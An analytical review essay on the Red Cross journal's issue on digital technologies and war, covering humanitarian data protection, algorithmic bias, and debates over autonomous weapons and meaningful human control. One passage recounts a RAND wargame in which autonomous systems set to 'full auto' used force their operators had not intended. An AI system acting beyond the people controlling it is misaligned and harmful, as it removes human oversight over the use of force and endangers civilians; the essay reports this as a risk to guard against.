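# "Digital technologies and war": issue 913 of the International Review of the Red Cross

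## What the issue contains and who speaks in it

The International Review of the Red Cross is a peer-reviewed journal about humanitarian law, policy and action in armed conflict. It dates from 1869 and now appears three times a year. Cambridge University Press publishes it with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict. Issue 913, "Digital technologies and war", contains twelve signed articles on its theme, an editorial, an interview, two testimonies and, at the back, a set of ICRC papers and report summaries. The subjects range from cash sent by mobile phone to weapons that strike without a human operator choosing the target.

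Bruno Demeyere was editor-in-chief. Saman Rejali, a law and policy adviser at the ICRC, was thematic editor. Rejali wrote the editorial with Yannick Heiniger, a former ICRC partnerships manager who had moved to the San Francisco office of Swissnex, a Swiss science and innovation network.

The issue is dated April 2020, but Cambridge University Press put it online on 18 March 2021, according to the publisher's record for the *IRC volume 102 issue 913 Cover and Front matter* (2021). Rejali and Heiniger explain the delay in their editorial, *The role of digital technologies in humanitarian law, policy and action*. Production was just starting when the coronavirus pandemic arrived. Women declined invitations more often than men, and several who had agreed to write dropped out, which the editors connect with the double load of housework and paid work. The editors extended the timetable so that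 men would not dominate the final list of contributors, which had 0.82 women for every man.

The cover date is misleading, since several authors discuss the pandemic at length and checked their web references in January 2021. The ICRC released its recommendations on autonomous weapons in May 2021, about two months after the issue went online. The published issue therefore had little time to influence them, though ICRC staff could have read manuscripts earlier.

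### Who speaks for the ICRC

The editors state below the issue's table of contents that articles reflect only their authors' views: "Only texts bearing an ICRC signature may be ascribed to the institution."

Two texts plainly pass that test, and both are ICRC position papers. One covers artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict. The other covers cyber operations and international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties fight wars and protects people who are not fighting or have stopped.

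It is harder to tell whose views the report summaries represent. The International Review of the Red Cross' *Reports* (2021) describes them as "ICRC-affiliated", but the affiliation varies. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, for example, is a joint publication with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), written by four named people. It is good evidence of what ICRC specialists thought in June 2020, but weaker evidence of settled ICRC policy than a position paper would be.

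The signed articles express personal views, even when ICRC employees wrote them. Laurent Gisel, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Knut Dörmann, who wrote on cyber operations, were ICRC lawyers. Massimo Marelli, who wrote on the cyber security of aid organisations, ran the ICRC's data protection office. Jo Burton led its work on cash assistance, and her article carries a note that the views are hers alone. Rejali and Heiniger add a similar note to the editorial. In practice, personal and institutional views are less separate than the rule suggests, since Burton also writes about what "we" at the ICRC will continue to do. The interview with Marelli and his colleague Delphine van Solinge is also borderline, because they describe their own work under the ICRC's name but without a formal institutional signature.

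In the front matter, the editors give special thanks to Neil Davison and Netta Goussac, who wrote the SIPRI report with two others. Specialists behind the ICRC's work on weapons therefore had some hand in the issue. This doesn't show that the signed articles had any effect on the ICRC.

### The legal and technical terms

Much of the second half of the issue concerns one rule of IHL, distinction. Under this rule, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.

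An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. As Rejali and Heiniger put it, the user therefore does not know which specific target the weapon will strike, or where or when. The ICRC calls selecting and attacking a target the "critical functions", which usefully narrows the debate to those two tasks. A drone that takes off and navigates by itself, but waits for a person to choose the target and order the strike, has no autonomy in its critical functions.

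The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is the standard example. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there while its sensor searches for radar emissions, and when a signal matches the stored description of a target (the "target profile"), it dives onto the emitter and explodes. The operators choose the area and the type of target, but the match determines which radar the weapon hits and when. The Harpy is one of the easier cases for distinction because military radars are comparatively easy to tell from civilian objects by their signals, though the signal doesn't show who is near the antenna.

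States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of weapon. The CCW's parties later gave the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, whose members are appointed by states.

### Two reasons for one theme

Rejali and Heiniger give two reasons for devoting a whole issue to digital technology. Digital tools are changing how aid organisations work, and with that how they treat the people they serve. Parties to conflicts also use digital technologies as means and methods of warfare, which brings the technologies under IHL.

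The contents follow that division fairly closely. The first half has sections on humanitarian action and business. In it, Andrew Hoskins asks why digital media have not transformed responses to suffering in war, and Ilia Siatitsa writes about surveillance and freedom of assembly. In the second half, Nema Milaninia covers bias in machine learning, Frank Sauer the regulation of autonomous weapons, and Amandeep Gill the forums in which states negotiate. The cyber section follows and contains the two contributions by ICRC staff and a Chinese perspective on the principle of distinction by Zhixiong Huang and Yaohui Ying. Two other articles, on the treatment of prisoners of war and on nineteenth-century conflict photography, fall outside the theme.

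Rejali and Heiniger see trust as the common theme. They name three sources of risk in aid work: surveillance, harmful information (misinformation, disinformation and hate speech), and the mishandling of personal data. Their sharpest criticism is that aid workers often weigh the risks and benefits without involving the people who will bear the risks.

The issue only partly makes up for this with testimonies from two people whom ICRC services helped. Matty, in Abidjan, found an uncle through an online gallery of photographs of people looking for their families. Zawadi reached her husband's family through an electronic version of the Red Cross message, which volunteers carry on tablets around villages in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. Neither describes being harmed by a digital tool, although an ICRC symposium report listed at the back of the issue describes a malware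 attack on the phones of Syrian refugees.

### Aid and the data it requires

Cash aid illustrates the problem well because its benefits are so large. Burton's *"Doing no harm" in the digital age* reports that aid organisations delivered $5.6 billion in cash and vouchers in 2019, or 17.9% of international humanitarian assistance. Use had doubled in three years. Digital payments can reach hundreds of thousands of people within minutes, and staff don't have to transport large amounts of banknotes by car.

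But a digital payment must usually go through a bank or mobile-money company, and international rules against financial crime require these businesses to verify their customers' identities. The around one billion people who have no official proof of identity are the first to lose out if an agency switches entirely to digital payments.

For everyone else, the risks begin when the agency passes their details to the company and loses control of them. The authorities may obtain the data for law enforcement. The company may use the data to judge creditworthiness, or compare the names with a list of debtors and deduct what a person owes from the aid. The metadata, which records who paid whom, when and where, can expose a recipient's relatives and friends, including people who never had contact with the aid programme.

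Burton argues that digital payments are worth having if agencies reassess the risks each time, do so together with the recipients, and keep cash or goods available for anyone who refuses to hand over personal data. She acknowledges that the safeguards have drawbacks. For instance, an agency can protect a recipient by sending the bank a code number and an amount instead of a name, but the recipient then gets no personal account, and so none of the access to financial services that advocates of digital payment often promise.

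Two of her examples show why the answer varies. In Taliban-controlled parts of Afghanistan, people trusted the ICRC with their phone numbers but worried about what the mobile-money companies would do with their data. In Ukraine, people told ICRC staff that the authorities already had everything, so one more database made no difference.

Burton doesn't measure how great the danger is. She cites no case in which payment data led an armed group to someone receiving aid, and her argument rests on what such data could reveal and on what people fear. This justifies precautions, but an agency can't judge from it how much speed to give up for them. The general worry has lasted. *The State of the World's Cash 2023* (2023), from the CALP Network, an organisation that works on cash aid, reported that digital payments were still increasing, that data responsibility needed more action, and that few people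 in the sector talked about cyber security.

#### Consent and the law

Burton calls freely given consent in a crisis "a misnomer", particularly where a person must agree to data processing to get help. Theodora Gazi, a lawyer, and Alexandros Gazis, a computer scientist, are more hopeful. In *Humanitarian aid in the age of COVID-19* (2021), they look at "big data", meaning very large and varied collections such as phone records, satellite images and text messages from the public, and ask how aid agencies can analyse it under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR covers organisations based in the EU wherever they work, and others that target their services at people living there.

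For sensitive data, such as health records, they identify three legal bases that an aid agency can use:

- Explicit consent, which requires that people understand what they are agreeing to and can withdraw. Gazi and Gazis think a pop-up window or a text message in plain local language can do this.
- Vital interests, which covers life-saving work when the person cannot consent. It does not stretch to research or to reports for donors.
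- Public interest in public health, which an agency might invoke when it supports the authorities in an epidemic. Here they warn that the agency could end up aiding state surveillance.

They conclude that there is "no real dilemma" between using data effectively and complying with the GDPR, but their own analysis gives reasons to doubt this. They acknowledge a clash between the law, which requires agencies to collect as little data as they need, and big data, which depends on volume. They also concede that true anonymity is sometimes impossible, because someone can combine several harmless data sets to identify a person in a small group. Even a clear text message doesn't address Burton's objection, which concerns the pressure on the person reading it. The GDPR is, however, consistent with her view that consent is the wrong basis when the data are necessary for life-saving aid.

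Gazi and Gazis sensibly conclude from their examples that asylum forecasts help with short-term planning but fail when politics changes. In October 2015 the Swedish Migration Agency forecast 140,000 to 190,000 asylum seekers for the year, and about 163,000 applied. For 2016 it forecast at least 100,000, but only 28,939 came after the EU made a deal with Turkey and states closed the Balkan route.

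#### Survivors of sexual violence

*The struggle against sexual violence in conflict* (Sandvik and Lohne, 2021) describes the issue's harshest case of people giving up data in return for help. It uses the term "digital body" for the images, biometrics and other stored information that represent a survivor and over which she has little control. Sandvik and Lohne argue that neglecting the security of the digital body may do as much damage as neglecting the physical one. They include men and boys in their definition of victims, but draw mostly on research about women.

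"The struggle against sexual violence in conflict: Investigating the digital turn" examines technology used in prevention, medical and practical help, documentation and trials, and identifies a problem at each stage. Free phones may let women at risk call for help, but they may also reveal the women's location and put them under pressure to "produce cases" that prove the scheme works. Survivors often have to repeat their story to one organisation after another. A single recorded testimony, protected by access codes that the survivor holds, might spare them that if the system could withstand intrusion and every organisation accepted the recording. Digital identity would help prosecutors keep in touch with witnesses, but it would also leave survivors traceable for years and on call for a trial.

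Data also move between organisations with different aims. Humanitarian agencies want to meet urgent needs and keep their access to people in danger, human rights groups want to expose abuses, and prosecutors want convictions. Some humanitarian organisations refuse to cooperate with the International Criminal Court because an armed group may shut them out if it thinks that aid workers collect evidence. Sandvik and Lohne ask how much visibility survivors owe to anyone, which consent forms and better encryption cannot settle.

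The article presents a framework more than results. It describes research on technology and wartime sexual violence as scarce, and borrows many examples from peacetime. Some practical guidance has since appeared. *Digital Investigations of Systematic and Conflict-Related Sexual Violence* (Koenig, 2025) presents the pilot version of a guide for investigators who use open-source material such as online videos and posts. The guide is meant to reduce the risks of this work as well as improve it.

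#### Ethics without accountability

Michael Pizzi, Mila Romanoff and Tim Engelhardt, who according to the editorial are at the UN Secretary-General's initiative on big data and AI, write about software that analyses such data and makes or supports decisions. They argue that ethical principles for AI are necessary but not enough. An organisation can adopt good principles and still have nobody accountable when a system harms someone. They therefore want international human rights law as the baseline, with ethics filling gaps and raising standards above the legal minimum.

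Pizzi, Romanoff and Engelhardt's case depends partly on how AI systems work. Rejali and Heiniger quote them on the "black box" problem: the people who design or use a system often cannot see how it reached a decision. If it wrongly leaves a family off an aid list, the agency may be unable to give the family reasons it could contest. Pizzi, Romanoff and Engelhardt also expect that organisations needing analysis quickly or at scale will let such systems replace human judgement, and that the human overseers will often overlook the risks. Human rights law gives the family a claim that a voluntary code does not, but it does not show how the system reached its decision. An agency would still need records, audits and someone with the power to reverse the decision.

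In *Lost in digital translation*, Pierrick Devidal, a senior policy adviser at the ICRC, criticizes the continuing pressure on the humanitarian sector to adopt technologies first and ask questions later. He writes that competition and the wish to stay relevant too often drive humanitarian innovation, and that the principles of humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence become afterthoughts.

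## Three authors on governing autonomous weapons and military AI

Accountability is also the main concern in the articles on weapons. Frank Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), argues for a binding rule that people must keep control over the use of force. Amandeep Gill, in *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict* (2021), prefers to build on shared principles and keep several kinds of agreement available. Gill is an Indian diplomat who chaired the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018. Nema Milaninia, in *Biases in machine learning models and big data analytics* (2021), examines the flaws that AI systems pick up from the people and records they learn from.

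Sauer, a researcher at Bundeswehr University in Munich, belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so he is not a neutral observer. According to its Cambridge University Press page, his article *Stepping back from the brink* went online on 3 February 2021. The full issue followed about six weeks later.

### Autonomy as a function

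Diplomats spent much of the first two or three years of the CCW talks trying to define autonomous weapons. Sauer thinks this was a mistake from the start. Arms control has often worked by defining a type of hardware and counting it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But armed forces can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and an inspector looking at a tank from the outside can't tell how far its gun depends on the crew. The sensor, the software and the launcher can also sit at different points in a network, so inspectors enforcing a numerical cap would have no definite unit to count.

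He starts instead from the steps of an attack, which armed forces call the targeting cycle: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it and assessing the result. Machines already do some of this work, such as navigation. On this functional view, a weapon is autonomous when it completes the whole cycle, including the critical functions, without a person. The sophistication of its software doesn't matter. For decades, ships have carried close-in defence guns that can fire without human input or machine learning.

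Some states wanted to call such guns "automatic" and so keep them out of the talks. Sauer replies that engineers have no agreed line between automatic and autonomous, and that what the weapon attacks is more important. Autonomous fire against mortar shells protects soldiers and raises no humanitarian concern, whereas the debate began because of weapons that might target people.

He therefore proposes that states accept a positive legal duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a standard that the NGO Article 36 introduced. The duty would specify which functions a person must perform, whatever the weapon.

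Sauer compares a frigate and a tank to show how the duty would work. The frigate's combat system fires by itself, but only at incoming anti-ship missiles, and the crew uses the autonomous mode for brief periods at sea, where there is little else to hit. Sauer counts this as human control, even though the machine selects and engages targets, because people exercised control earlier, when they designed the system and decided to switch it on. An AI-enabled gun on a battle tank in a city also selects and engages targets by itself, but civilians may be anywhere around it and within its reach. A person who understands the situation well enough to make an informed decision would therefore have to trigger every shell.

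The comparison is convincing at both extremes but less helpful for cases in between, such as a weapon that spends an hour hunting armoured vehicles along a country road. Sauer accepts that no single standard fits every case. A treaty could hardly list them all, so it would need general wording backed by a more detailed scheme, like the one the SIPRI and ICRC report on human control began to work out.

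### Speed and its dangers

Sauer sets out the military case for autonomy. A remotely controlled weapon has to wait for its operator, and a faster enemy system could strike during the delay. It also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, hijack or detect. Autonomous weapons can operate without that link, so one person can run dozens or hundreds of them, including swarms that overwhelm defences. States gave up blinding lasers fairly easily because few commanders expected to need them, but autonomy could improve nearly every weapon states own.

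Supporters such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin also argue on moral grounds that machines don't panic or take revenge, and that they can hold their fire longer than a frightened soldier because they have no instinct for self-preservation. They add that machines might one day tell civilians from combatants more reliably than people do, and so comply better with IHL. Sauer thinks the technology of 2020 could not do this but accepts that later technology might.

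He replies that the advantages won't last, because rivals will soon have them too. Weapon autonomy is mostly software, which costs almost nothing to copy and which hackers can steal, and universities and civilian companies do much of the innovation. As an indicator, he cites a New America Foundation count of 38 countries with armed drones. That count is now out of date. Both armies in the war in Ukraine have since used cheap drones in enormous numbers, and some models can complete an attack after jamming cuts the radio link. An operator has usually picked the target beforehand, so these drones are better evidence for his point that the technology spreads quickly than for the arrival of full autonomy.

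Errors will spread with the software, and enemies will try to cause more. Sauer cites an industry rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code, or 500 to 2,500 in a program of five million lines. Researchers had shown that a little reflective tape on a stop sign could fool a car's image recognition. Armies also can't collect battlefield data as easily as car companies collect pictures of roads. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these examples are a poor guide to how often a weapon would fail in 2026. But military developers still face opponents who keep looking for new ways to deceive it, a problem civilian developers seldom face to the same degree.

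He worries most about escalation at machine speed. Trading algorithms sometimes react to one another in ways nobody intended and cause a "flash crash" within moments. Regulators can limit the damage in a stock market, but no regulator can step in between two hostile armies. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a wargame with simulated forces in which players set their systems to "full auto" to signal resolve. In one case, the systems met an unanticipated situation and used force that the humans had not intended.

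Sauer sets against this the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch in 1983 when a satellite reported American missile launches. Petrov judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. He later put it down to gut feeling, the odd nature of the supposed attack and his distrust of the warning system. (Sauer places the alarm during NATO's Able Archer exercise, but it came in September and the exercise in November.)

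One incident in one wargame shows that accidental escalation is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is. Petrov is also a selective example. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence operator mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down. Sauer concedes that people make mistakes. His better point is that they are less prone to mass error, whereas a fault in a program can affect every copy of it.

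He also wrote that machines could only recognise patterns and carry out predefined actions. This is no longer true of the best AI systems, which can work through unfamiliar problems in many fields, and one of them might well have doubted the satellite too. But even with better AI, two fast systems could still respond to each other before anyone on either side understood what was happening.

The same technology may unsettle nuclear deterrence even if no government lets a machine decide to launch. Sauer's example is Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship that can detect and pursue submarines. He acknowledges that experts dispute whether such ships could ever make missile submarines easy to find. But even the fear of losing its submarines gives a government a reason to fire early in a crisis.

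### What models learn from biased records

Arkin's hope that machines will respect the law better than soldiers depends partly on what the machines learn. Milaninia argues that machine learning models are highly susceptible to common human biases. The models can deepen racial, political and gender inequalities and distort the picture of what is happening in a conflict. Milaninia does not reject the technology, which investigators have used to look for mass graves in Mexico and evidence of war crimes in Syria.

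One incident Milaninia cites is the American airstrike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. The aircrew mistook the hospital for the Taliban-occupied building they were looking for. The mistake was human, but a model trained on military records would learn it too if those records still listed such a building as a correctly identified target.

A biased model can lead an attacker to strike civilians, in breach of the IHL principle of distinction, or to neglect the precautions IHL requires before an attack. States party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, must also review whether new weapons are legal. A state that checked only average accuracy in its review could approve a system whose errors fell mainly on one ethnic group.

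Intent is a further difficulty in international criminal law, because the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who honestly relied on a model that wrongly labelled a family as fighters may have committed no crime under the statute. The officer might then escape punishment, and the model can't be punished instead.

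Bias can also weaken the case against people who did intend their crimes. Judges often infer a plan from a pattern of crimes. In one judgment Milaninia cites, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal upheld a finding that a "discernible pattern" of forcible transfer was evidence of a common plan to displace Kosovo Albanians. A model can find patterns only in what people recorded, and survivors of sexual violence often don't report it. A search of the available reports could therefore make a systematic campaign of rape look like a few scattered crimes. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must also investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally, which becomes harder if their software ranks documents by how well they fit an existing theory.

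Three later posts on the ICRC's law and policy blog widen the problem beyond data. *Falling under the radar* (2024) traces bias to the data, to design and development, and to use, so a clean data set alone would not remove it. In *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (2024), Bode and Bhila link bias to a rule of customary IHL against adverse distinction, meaning worse treatment on grounds such as race, sex or religion. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) warns that a biased system may treat civilians as threats or fail to register them.

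*Because We Take Our Values to War*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, proposes a stricter standard, which would judge autonomous weapons by whether they can be free of algorithmic bias as well as by the principles of IHL. No weapon or soldier would meet this standard if it were taken literally. It would be more practical to measure how often a system misidentifies people from different groups and keep it out of use if the differences are large.

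### The dignity argument

Sauer would object to an autonomous weapon aimed at people even if it never hit a civilian, because he thinks it would violate human dignity. Letting an algorithm decide to kill reduces the victim to a data point, and the machine does not understand what its action means. He argues that the least a person can do when killing another in war, even a combatant, is to recognise the death and carry it on their conscience. A society that spares its soldiers this burden also risks losing respect for human life.

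Critics of the dignity objection include Amanda Sharkey, who has written on robot ethics, and Deane-Peter Baker, who calls the objection awkward. According to Sauer, critics usually complain that dignity has several meanings and no agreed definition. He answers that IHL already relies on concepts that are hard to define. It describes civilians only by what they are not, and commanders have to judge proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, case by case. Dignity also appears in the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court relied on it to strike down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked aeroplane.

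This is a good answer to the complaint about definitions. But Sauer needs to show that a lawful killing becomes wrong when a machine selects the target, and the German case shows only that dignity can forbid a killing. The court objected to using innocent passengers as instruments to save others, and under the law it struck down, humans would have made the decision and fired the missile.

Older weapons are a harder problem for Sauer. An artillery shell cannot recognise anyone, and a gunner who fires at a map reference may know nothing about the people there. If it is enough that the gunner chose to fire, the officer who launches an autonomous weapon has made a choice too. The moral difference seems to lie in how much each knew about who would die, which brings the argument back to the quality of human control. Sauer makes an exception for a frigate under massed attack, whose autonomous defences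 might kill the crews of enemy aircraft. He says the exception must not rest on weighing lives against each other, but it is hard to see what else would justify it.

Sharkey grants that the argument could help campaigners because it provokes a strong reaction. Sauer relies on that reaction politically. He cites polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in which opposition to autonomous weapons rose from 56% in 2016 to 61% in 2018, with 52% opposed in the United States, 59% in China and 60% in Russia. People answered before the war in Ukraine and before most of them had used a capable AI system, so the polls don't measure opinion in 2026. Public opposition has not yet produced the binding rule he hoped it would encourage.

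### Gill's principles and the weapon's life cycle

Gill begins by listing seven features of treaty forums that suit digital technology badly. The most obvious is the shortage of time, as the CCW's expert group had only five working days on autonomous weapons in 2017, ten in 2018 and seven in 2019. Its agenda also depends on a mandate that states negotiate in advance. Most participants come from one specialised field, while private companies develop most of the technology, and some run platforms with more users than most countries have people. Gill saw no exchanges with industry while he was at two UN disarmament forums from 2010 to 2017.

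The remaining features concern what the forums are used to controlling. Arms controllers prefer objects they can count and treaties they can verify. Nuclear inspectors can watch for the separation of plutonium from spent fuel, but software has no comparable step to monitor. Police may stop a terrorist plot with the same code that someone else uses as malware. Gill's view of hardware is thus much the same as Sauer's.

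Gill's group made progress by postponing the questions most likely to stop it. In 2017 it agreed that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. States have found it much harder to agree on this for cyber operations. Disagreements went into a chair's summary, where they could not block the agreed text. In April 2018 the group held what Gill calls a "LEGO exercise", in which delegates assembled possible characteristics of autonomous weapons without choosing a definition.

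That August it agreed on ten guiding principles. Gill's list includes human responsibility, accountability for the use of force, legal reviews of weapons, safeguards against hacking and proliferation, risk assessment during development, and a warning against thinking of machines as human. He leaves out one of the ten, that states should consider how the technology might help them comply with IHL, which is close to Arkin's case for autonomy. An eleventh principle, added in 2019, concerns the interaction between people and machines, which may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law.

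Gill uses the stages to divide the work. A diagram from the 2018 talks follows a weapon from the first political decision, through development, testing and use, to the assessment afterwards, and marks the points at which people can intervene. Industry standards, national regulation and international norms each cover part of the sequence. Gill compares these three levels to sliding doors, because international rules can also reach into the earlier stages of research and testing, which the diagram appears to leave to companies and governments. They already do so when a state reviews a new weapon under IHL.

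Under his proposals for cyber security, for example, companies would lead on standards for robust software and for reporting vulnerabilities, national laws would implement rules on tracing attacks, and governments would negotiate international law. For weapons, the approach has a clear advantage in dealing with the biases that Milaninia describes, because a developer or a tester might be able to correct a bad data set, while a commander in a tank can't.

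### A binding rule or one option among several

Sauer's practical plan closely resembles Gill's. He wants states to agree on common language, study real weapons and scenarios together, and then write standards that vary with the weapon and its mission. He sees these as steps towards a binding duty of human control. Gill thinks negotiators should put less emphasis on treaties. The 2018 report offered four options: a binding instrument, a political declaration, practical measures to improve compliance, and no new measures because IHL already applies. Gill says principles can lead to binding rules but doesn't make such rules the goal.

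In the meantime, Gill would add three things to the principles. First, states would reach practical understandings on weapons reviews and on how people and machines work together. Second, they would regularly discuss new technology with industry present. These discussions would also cover decision-support systems, which give military staff analysis or recommendations and leave the decision to a person. Third, governments would apply all this at home and share their experience in Geneva, where he expects peer pressure to raise standards.

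Sauer and Gill even interpret "meaningful human control" differently. Sauer sees it as the content of a new legal obligation. Gill recalls that in 2017 it appealed to some because it seemed to offer a way to comply with IHL without negotiating more rules, and that others distrusted it for the same reason.

Peer pressure looks weak against a military advantage as large as the one Sauer describes, and governments that share experience voluntarily can choose what to leave out. The ICRC called for binding rules in May 2021. But Sauer offers no way to verify the duty he proposes, even though he says that inspectors can't see autonomy from the outside. Gill at least suggests that companies or national authorities could audit design methods, training data and test results. A treaty would probably need the same audits, so much of Gill's programme is worth carrying out under either plan. A treaty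 would also create an obligation that other states could invoke if a government broke it.

Sauer did not expect the CCW to produce binding rules. He forecast that the talks would probably yield no more than "soft law", such as a political declaration or a catalogue of best practices, and thought they might break down altogether. Gill hoped that the CCW's 2021 Review Conference would adopt his scheme, but it did not. The talks have continued. In November 2023 the CCW's parties asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding in advance what kind it would be, and in November 2026 they gave experts two years to draw up a text but still left open whether it would be binding. Nearly six years on, Sauer's forecast has held. Gill claimed that principles can grow into binding rules, but this has not yet happened in this field.

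## The ICRC's own papers and its 2021 recommendations

The ICRC called for binding rules after several years of its own work, and issue 913 contains two products of that work. One is the ICRC position paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*. The other is the executive summary of *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report by ICRC and SIPRI specialists. Both texts are older than the issue. The position paper is an edited version of a June 2019 paper, with references added up to July 2020, and the ICRC now dates it "2019 (updated in 2021)".

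### Three uses of AI in war

The ICRC does not oppose new military technology as such, and it accepts that precise weapons can help armed forces spare civilians. It worries about three overlapping uses of AI.

The most urgent issue is autonomy in weapons. Most existing autonomous weapons follow simple programmed rules, so an engineer can predict what will trigger them. A machine learning system derives its rules from data, and even its developer may not know what those rules are. It may also respond differently if the same situation recurs.

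In cyber warfare, software could search for weaknesses in an enemy's network, or defend a network and launch counter-attacks automatically. The ICRC thinks some such systems might count as "digital autonomous weapons" and raise the same questions about human control. AI also aids information warfare by making false information easier to produce and harder to recognise.

The ICRC says decision-making is perhaps the broadest military use of AI. Decision-support systems can combine sensor readings, intercepted communications, social media and biometric data, and then recommend whom to attack, whom to detain and for how long. The ICRC foresees a "personalization of warfare", in which an algorithm gathers what is known about a person and determines whether they are a target. The ICRC treats the software as an autonomous weapon system if it starts the attack itself, but when a person decides, the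 software remains a tool, at least formally.

### What "human-centred" asks of a commander

The ICRC bases the phrase on the legal point that the rules of IHL are addressed to people, and that combatants cannot hand their responsibility to software.

Suppose a decision-support system marks a house as an enemy command post and recommends an air strike. The commander still has to judge whether the house is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The commander must also consider precautions, such as using a smaller bomb or striking at a different hour. The system can help with these judgements, for instance by estimating how many people are inside, but the commander makes the decision and is responsible if it is a bad one.

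The ICRC gives four reasons why having a person in charge may achieve little in practice. The commander may not know what the system is doing when stepping in, or may have too little time. People tend to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. They may also feel that responsibility has shifted to the machine.

The ICRC's main suggestion is that systems may need to inform decisions at "human speed" instead of pushing them to "machine speed". This goes against one of the main reasons for buying such systems, and the ICRC doesn't say how much time a decision needs. It doesn't say, for example, whether six minutes per target is enough, which is the average for an officer who approves 100 targets in a ten-hour shift.

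The ICRC's 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warns that someone who attacks solely on a decision-support system's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC wants states to carry out legal reviews of such systems when they affect the use of weapons. It also points out that when several systems feed one another, a single error can pass through the whole planning process, and that training data can go out of date once fighting starts, because enemies change how they behave. But it sees useful applications, such as software that tracks civilians and alerts troops to their presence.

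Some of the position paper's technical examples are dated, such as the 3D-printed turtle that image-recognition software misidentified as a rifle. But the rubber-stamp problem can persist with better software, because a more accurate system gives the officer more reason to trust it and fewer chances to practise catching its mistakes.

### Three kinds of control

Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison, Netta Goussac and Moa Peldán Carlsson wrote *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which came out in June 2020. The International Review of the Red Cross printed the summary with SIPRI's permission. As the ICRC sets them out in its AI paper, the practical elements of human control fall into three groups:

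- Controls on the weapon limit what it may attack, for how long and over what area, and provide ways to deactivate it or make it fail safely.
- Controls on the environment limit where people may use it, depending above all on how many civilians and civilian objects are there.
- Controls through human–machine interaction require people to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, and require the weapon to work in a predictable and transparent way.

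This gives negotiators more to work with than the words "human control". Sauer's examples of a frigate and a tank leave open cases such as a weapon that spends an hour searching a country road for armoured vehicles to attack. A commander could shorten the hour, choose a smaller stretch of road, close it to civilian traffic, or keep an operator ready to call the weapon back. It is hard to decide how far one control can make up for the lack of another. Closing the road might justify lighter supervision, but only for as long as civilians are kept off it.

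### The recommendations of 12 May 2021

The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits, but it had left open whether these should be binding law, policy standards or shared practices. In its position of 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) came down in favour of new legally binding rules. It made three recommendations:

1. States should rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, preferably by prohibiting those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, whether because of their design or the way they are used.
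2. States should rule out the use of autonomous weapons to target human beings, preferably by prohibiting those "designed or used to apply force against persons".
3. States should regulate the design and use of all other autonomous weapons through a combination of limits. These cover the types of target, for example only military objectives by nature; the duration, geographical scope and scale of use; and the situations of use, for example only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. People must also be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it.

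A "military objective by nature", such as a missile, a warship or a military radar, is military however it is being used. A bus may be a military objective while it carries soldiers in the morning, but it is a civilian object again once it goes back to carrying only civilians. A weapon launched that morning might not detect the change.

People change status even faster, which is the ICRC's main legal reason for the ban on targeting them. IHL protects soldiers from attack once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, which they can do in many ways. The ICRC doubts that any target profile could capture these distinctions. It also objects on ethical grounds, much as Sauer does, that such a weapon reduces human life to sensor data. Its precedent is the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which are also triggered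 by their victims.

The ICRC also answers the argument that machines might obey IHL better than soldiers do. It says that people use autonomous weapons just as they use other weapons, so the fair comparison is between people who choose their targets and people who launch a weapon without knowing exactly what it will hit. That comparison is right, but the ICRC's further claim that autonomy always makes the difficulties worse is too strong. A weapon that checks its target again just before impact might spare a bus that an artillery shell would destroy, though testing would have to show whether it does so reliably.

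### The Harpy under these rules

The Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, would probably fall outside both bans. Its operators know what triggers it, and its target profile describes equipment, not people. They don't know which radar it will hit, but the ICRC acknowledges that the effects of every autonomous weapon are partly unpredictable, and the first ban requires only that they be "sufficiently" predictable. If an engineer replaced the stored signals with a machine learning model that changed the target profile during the flight, the weapon would fall under the first ban.

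The limits would affect the Harpy more. It meets the limit on target type, because a military radar is a military objective by nature. One Harpy can strike only once, but a commander who launched thirty would have to consider the scale of the attack. The commander would also have to keep the search area small and the flight short enough for the information about the area to stay reliable. The limits would allow an attack on an isolated radar site in a desert but not on a radar on the roof of an apartment block.

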